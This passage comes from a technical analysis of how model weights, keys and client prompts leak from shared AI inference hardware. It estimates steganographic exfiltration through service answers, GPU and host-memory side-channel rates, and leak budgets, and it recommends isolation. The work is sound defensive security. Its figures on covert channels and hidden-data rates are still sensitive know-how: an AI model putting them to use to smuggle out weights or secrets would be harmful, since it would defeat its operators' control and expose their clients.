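A public service has to rely on attackers being unable to use most of its traffic. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who hides data in a service's answers and collects it through as many as 200,000 fake accounts. If each account receives ten pages of text a day and a tenth of the bits can carry hidden data, the thief collects 4.8 billion bits a day, or 56,000 a second. By their formula, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take 16 years. Compressing the weights 32 times, which is more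 than their best-supported experiments achieved, would reduce this to 188 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, that compression would raise the thief's chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take about 118 days without compression and 4 days with it.

On a shared cluster, where the limit is placed matters as much as its size. The tampered library's data leaves through the second tenant's connection, so a limit on the first tenant's traffic would not affect it. A limit on the whole cluster's traffic would slow the leak, but it would have to be high enough for every tenant's legitimate use. If a hundred tenants each need 10 megabits a second, the cluster's limit is at least a gigabit a second, and at that rate a terabyte leaves in 2 hours and 13 minutes. To protect the weights, the limit has to apply to the combined outbound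 traffic of every machine that shares hardware with them, and none of those machines can run anything that needs a fast connection.

Published guidance from 2026 deals with shared hardware more briefly. Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security data centres can rate-limit their gateways. Elsewhere in the draft, they note that operators may share fractions of accelerators to keep them busy, and they list leakage between tenants and side-channel attacks among the risks. They also observe that AI data centres still lack established security standards. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids the problem by proposing separate facilities for running especially sensitive models, with strict partitioning and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security and emergency response, and acknowledges that limited connectivity,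 fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

### Which secrets may share hardware

An operator can divide the size of the smallest useful version of a secret by the time it has to stay secret, then compare the result with the total leak rate of the planned arrangement. The table does this for a period of one year. For weights, it assumes that a thief can compress them to 1.15 bits per parameter.

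| Secret | Smallest useful size | Rate that leaks it in a year | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived 256-bit key | 256 bits | one bit every 34 hours | outside the job, in hardware that never reveals it |
| A client's prompts | 32,000 bits, often far less | one bit every 16 minutes | own server, and a separate copy of the service if the client is sensitive |
| Adapter | 1.34 × 10⁹ bits | 42 bits a second | own server |
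| Weights, 40 billion parameters | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ bits | 1,500 bits a second | own server |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 1.15 × 10¹² bits | 36,000 bits a second | own servers, inside a traffic limit |

Two jobs may share a GPU if neither holds anything that the other's owner must not learn. Jobs that run public models on public data meet this condition if they hold no passwords or keys worth stealing. Jobs in the same security domain also meet it. For such jobs, an operator can choose among MPS, time-slicing and MIG based on speed and reliability alone.

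MIG does not make a GPU safe to share for any secret in the table. One channel between instances on a GH200 carried about 11,000 reliable bits a second, far above the limit for a 40-billion-parameter model. That rate is below the limit for a trillion-parameter model, but four such channels together would exceed it. Sharing a server but not its individual GPUs is much safer, though still not safe enough for an adapter. The channel through host memory carried 48 bits a second, slightly more than the 42 that would leak the adapter in a year. An operator should leave a wide margin for faster channels.

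This is why most secrets in the table get their own server, which has none of these channels. RAND also recommends separating the systems that process weights from other systems. The cost falls mainly on owners of small models and adapters, who can reduce it by running other work from the same security domain on the idle GPUs.

A separate server does not protect a key from the tampered library if the job answers questions from the public. Brown and colleagues cite a method that hides up to 5 bits in each word of a text. At that density, an attacker can collect a 256-bit key from one 52-word answer. The operator has to keep the key where the library cannot read it. Thiergart and colleagues propose storing keys in a secure element, a part of the accelerator that the host computer cannot access. If the job can use the key only by sending data to such a device for decryption, the library can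 misuse the key while it is running but cannot send it to anyone.

This matters more as more owners encrypt their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need the two highest security levels, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An attacker who copies a terabyte of encrypted weights can't use them without the 256-bit key. Unless the key is also confined, encryption reduces the amount the attacker has to leak from a terabyte to 256 bits.

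Prompts can also leak through answers. A 32,000-bit prompt needs about 6,400 words at 5 bits a word, which an attacker with a few accounts can collect in an afternoon. The library can leak prompts this way because the same job serves the victim and the attacker. If a hospital or law firm has its own copy of the service, and that copy's answers go only to the hospital or firm, the attacker will not receive anything the library hides in them. This arrangement is close to confinement as Lampson defined it.

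A leak budget for a group of machines makes sense only for large weights. It caps the total number of bits that may leave the group, through all exits, during the model's useful life. Suppose the owner of the trillion-parameter model allows a tenth of the smallest useful copy to leave in a year, assuming that a tenth of a model is worth little. That is 115 billion bits (about 14 gigabytes), or 4.8 million pages of uncompressed text at 24,000 bits a page. This is enough for about 1,300 people to each read ten pages a day.

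The budget has to cover logs, software traffic and experiment results as well as answers. It also restricts how the owner can train. Thiergart and colleagues would require any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and they warn that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They suggest carrying the day's updates between sites on disks, but call this idea speculative.

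Within the group, the budget does not protect keys or prompts. The same 14 gigabytes could hold 3.6 million prompts or 450 million keys, so an owner who has limited the traffic to protect the weights still has to place each of the smaller secrets separately.
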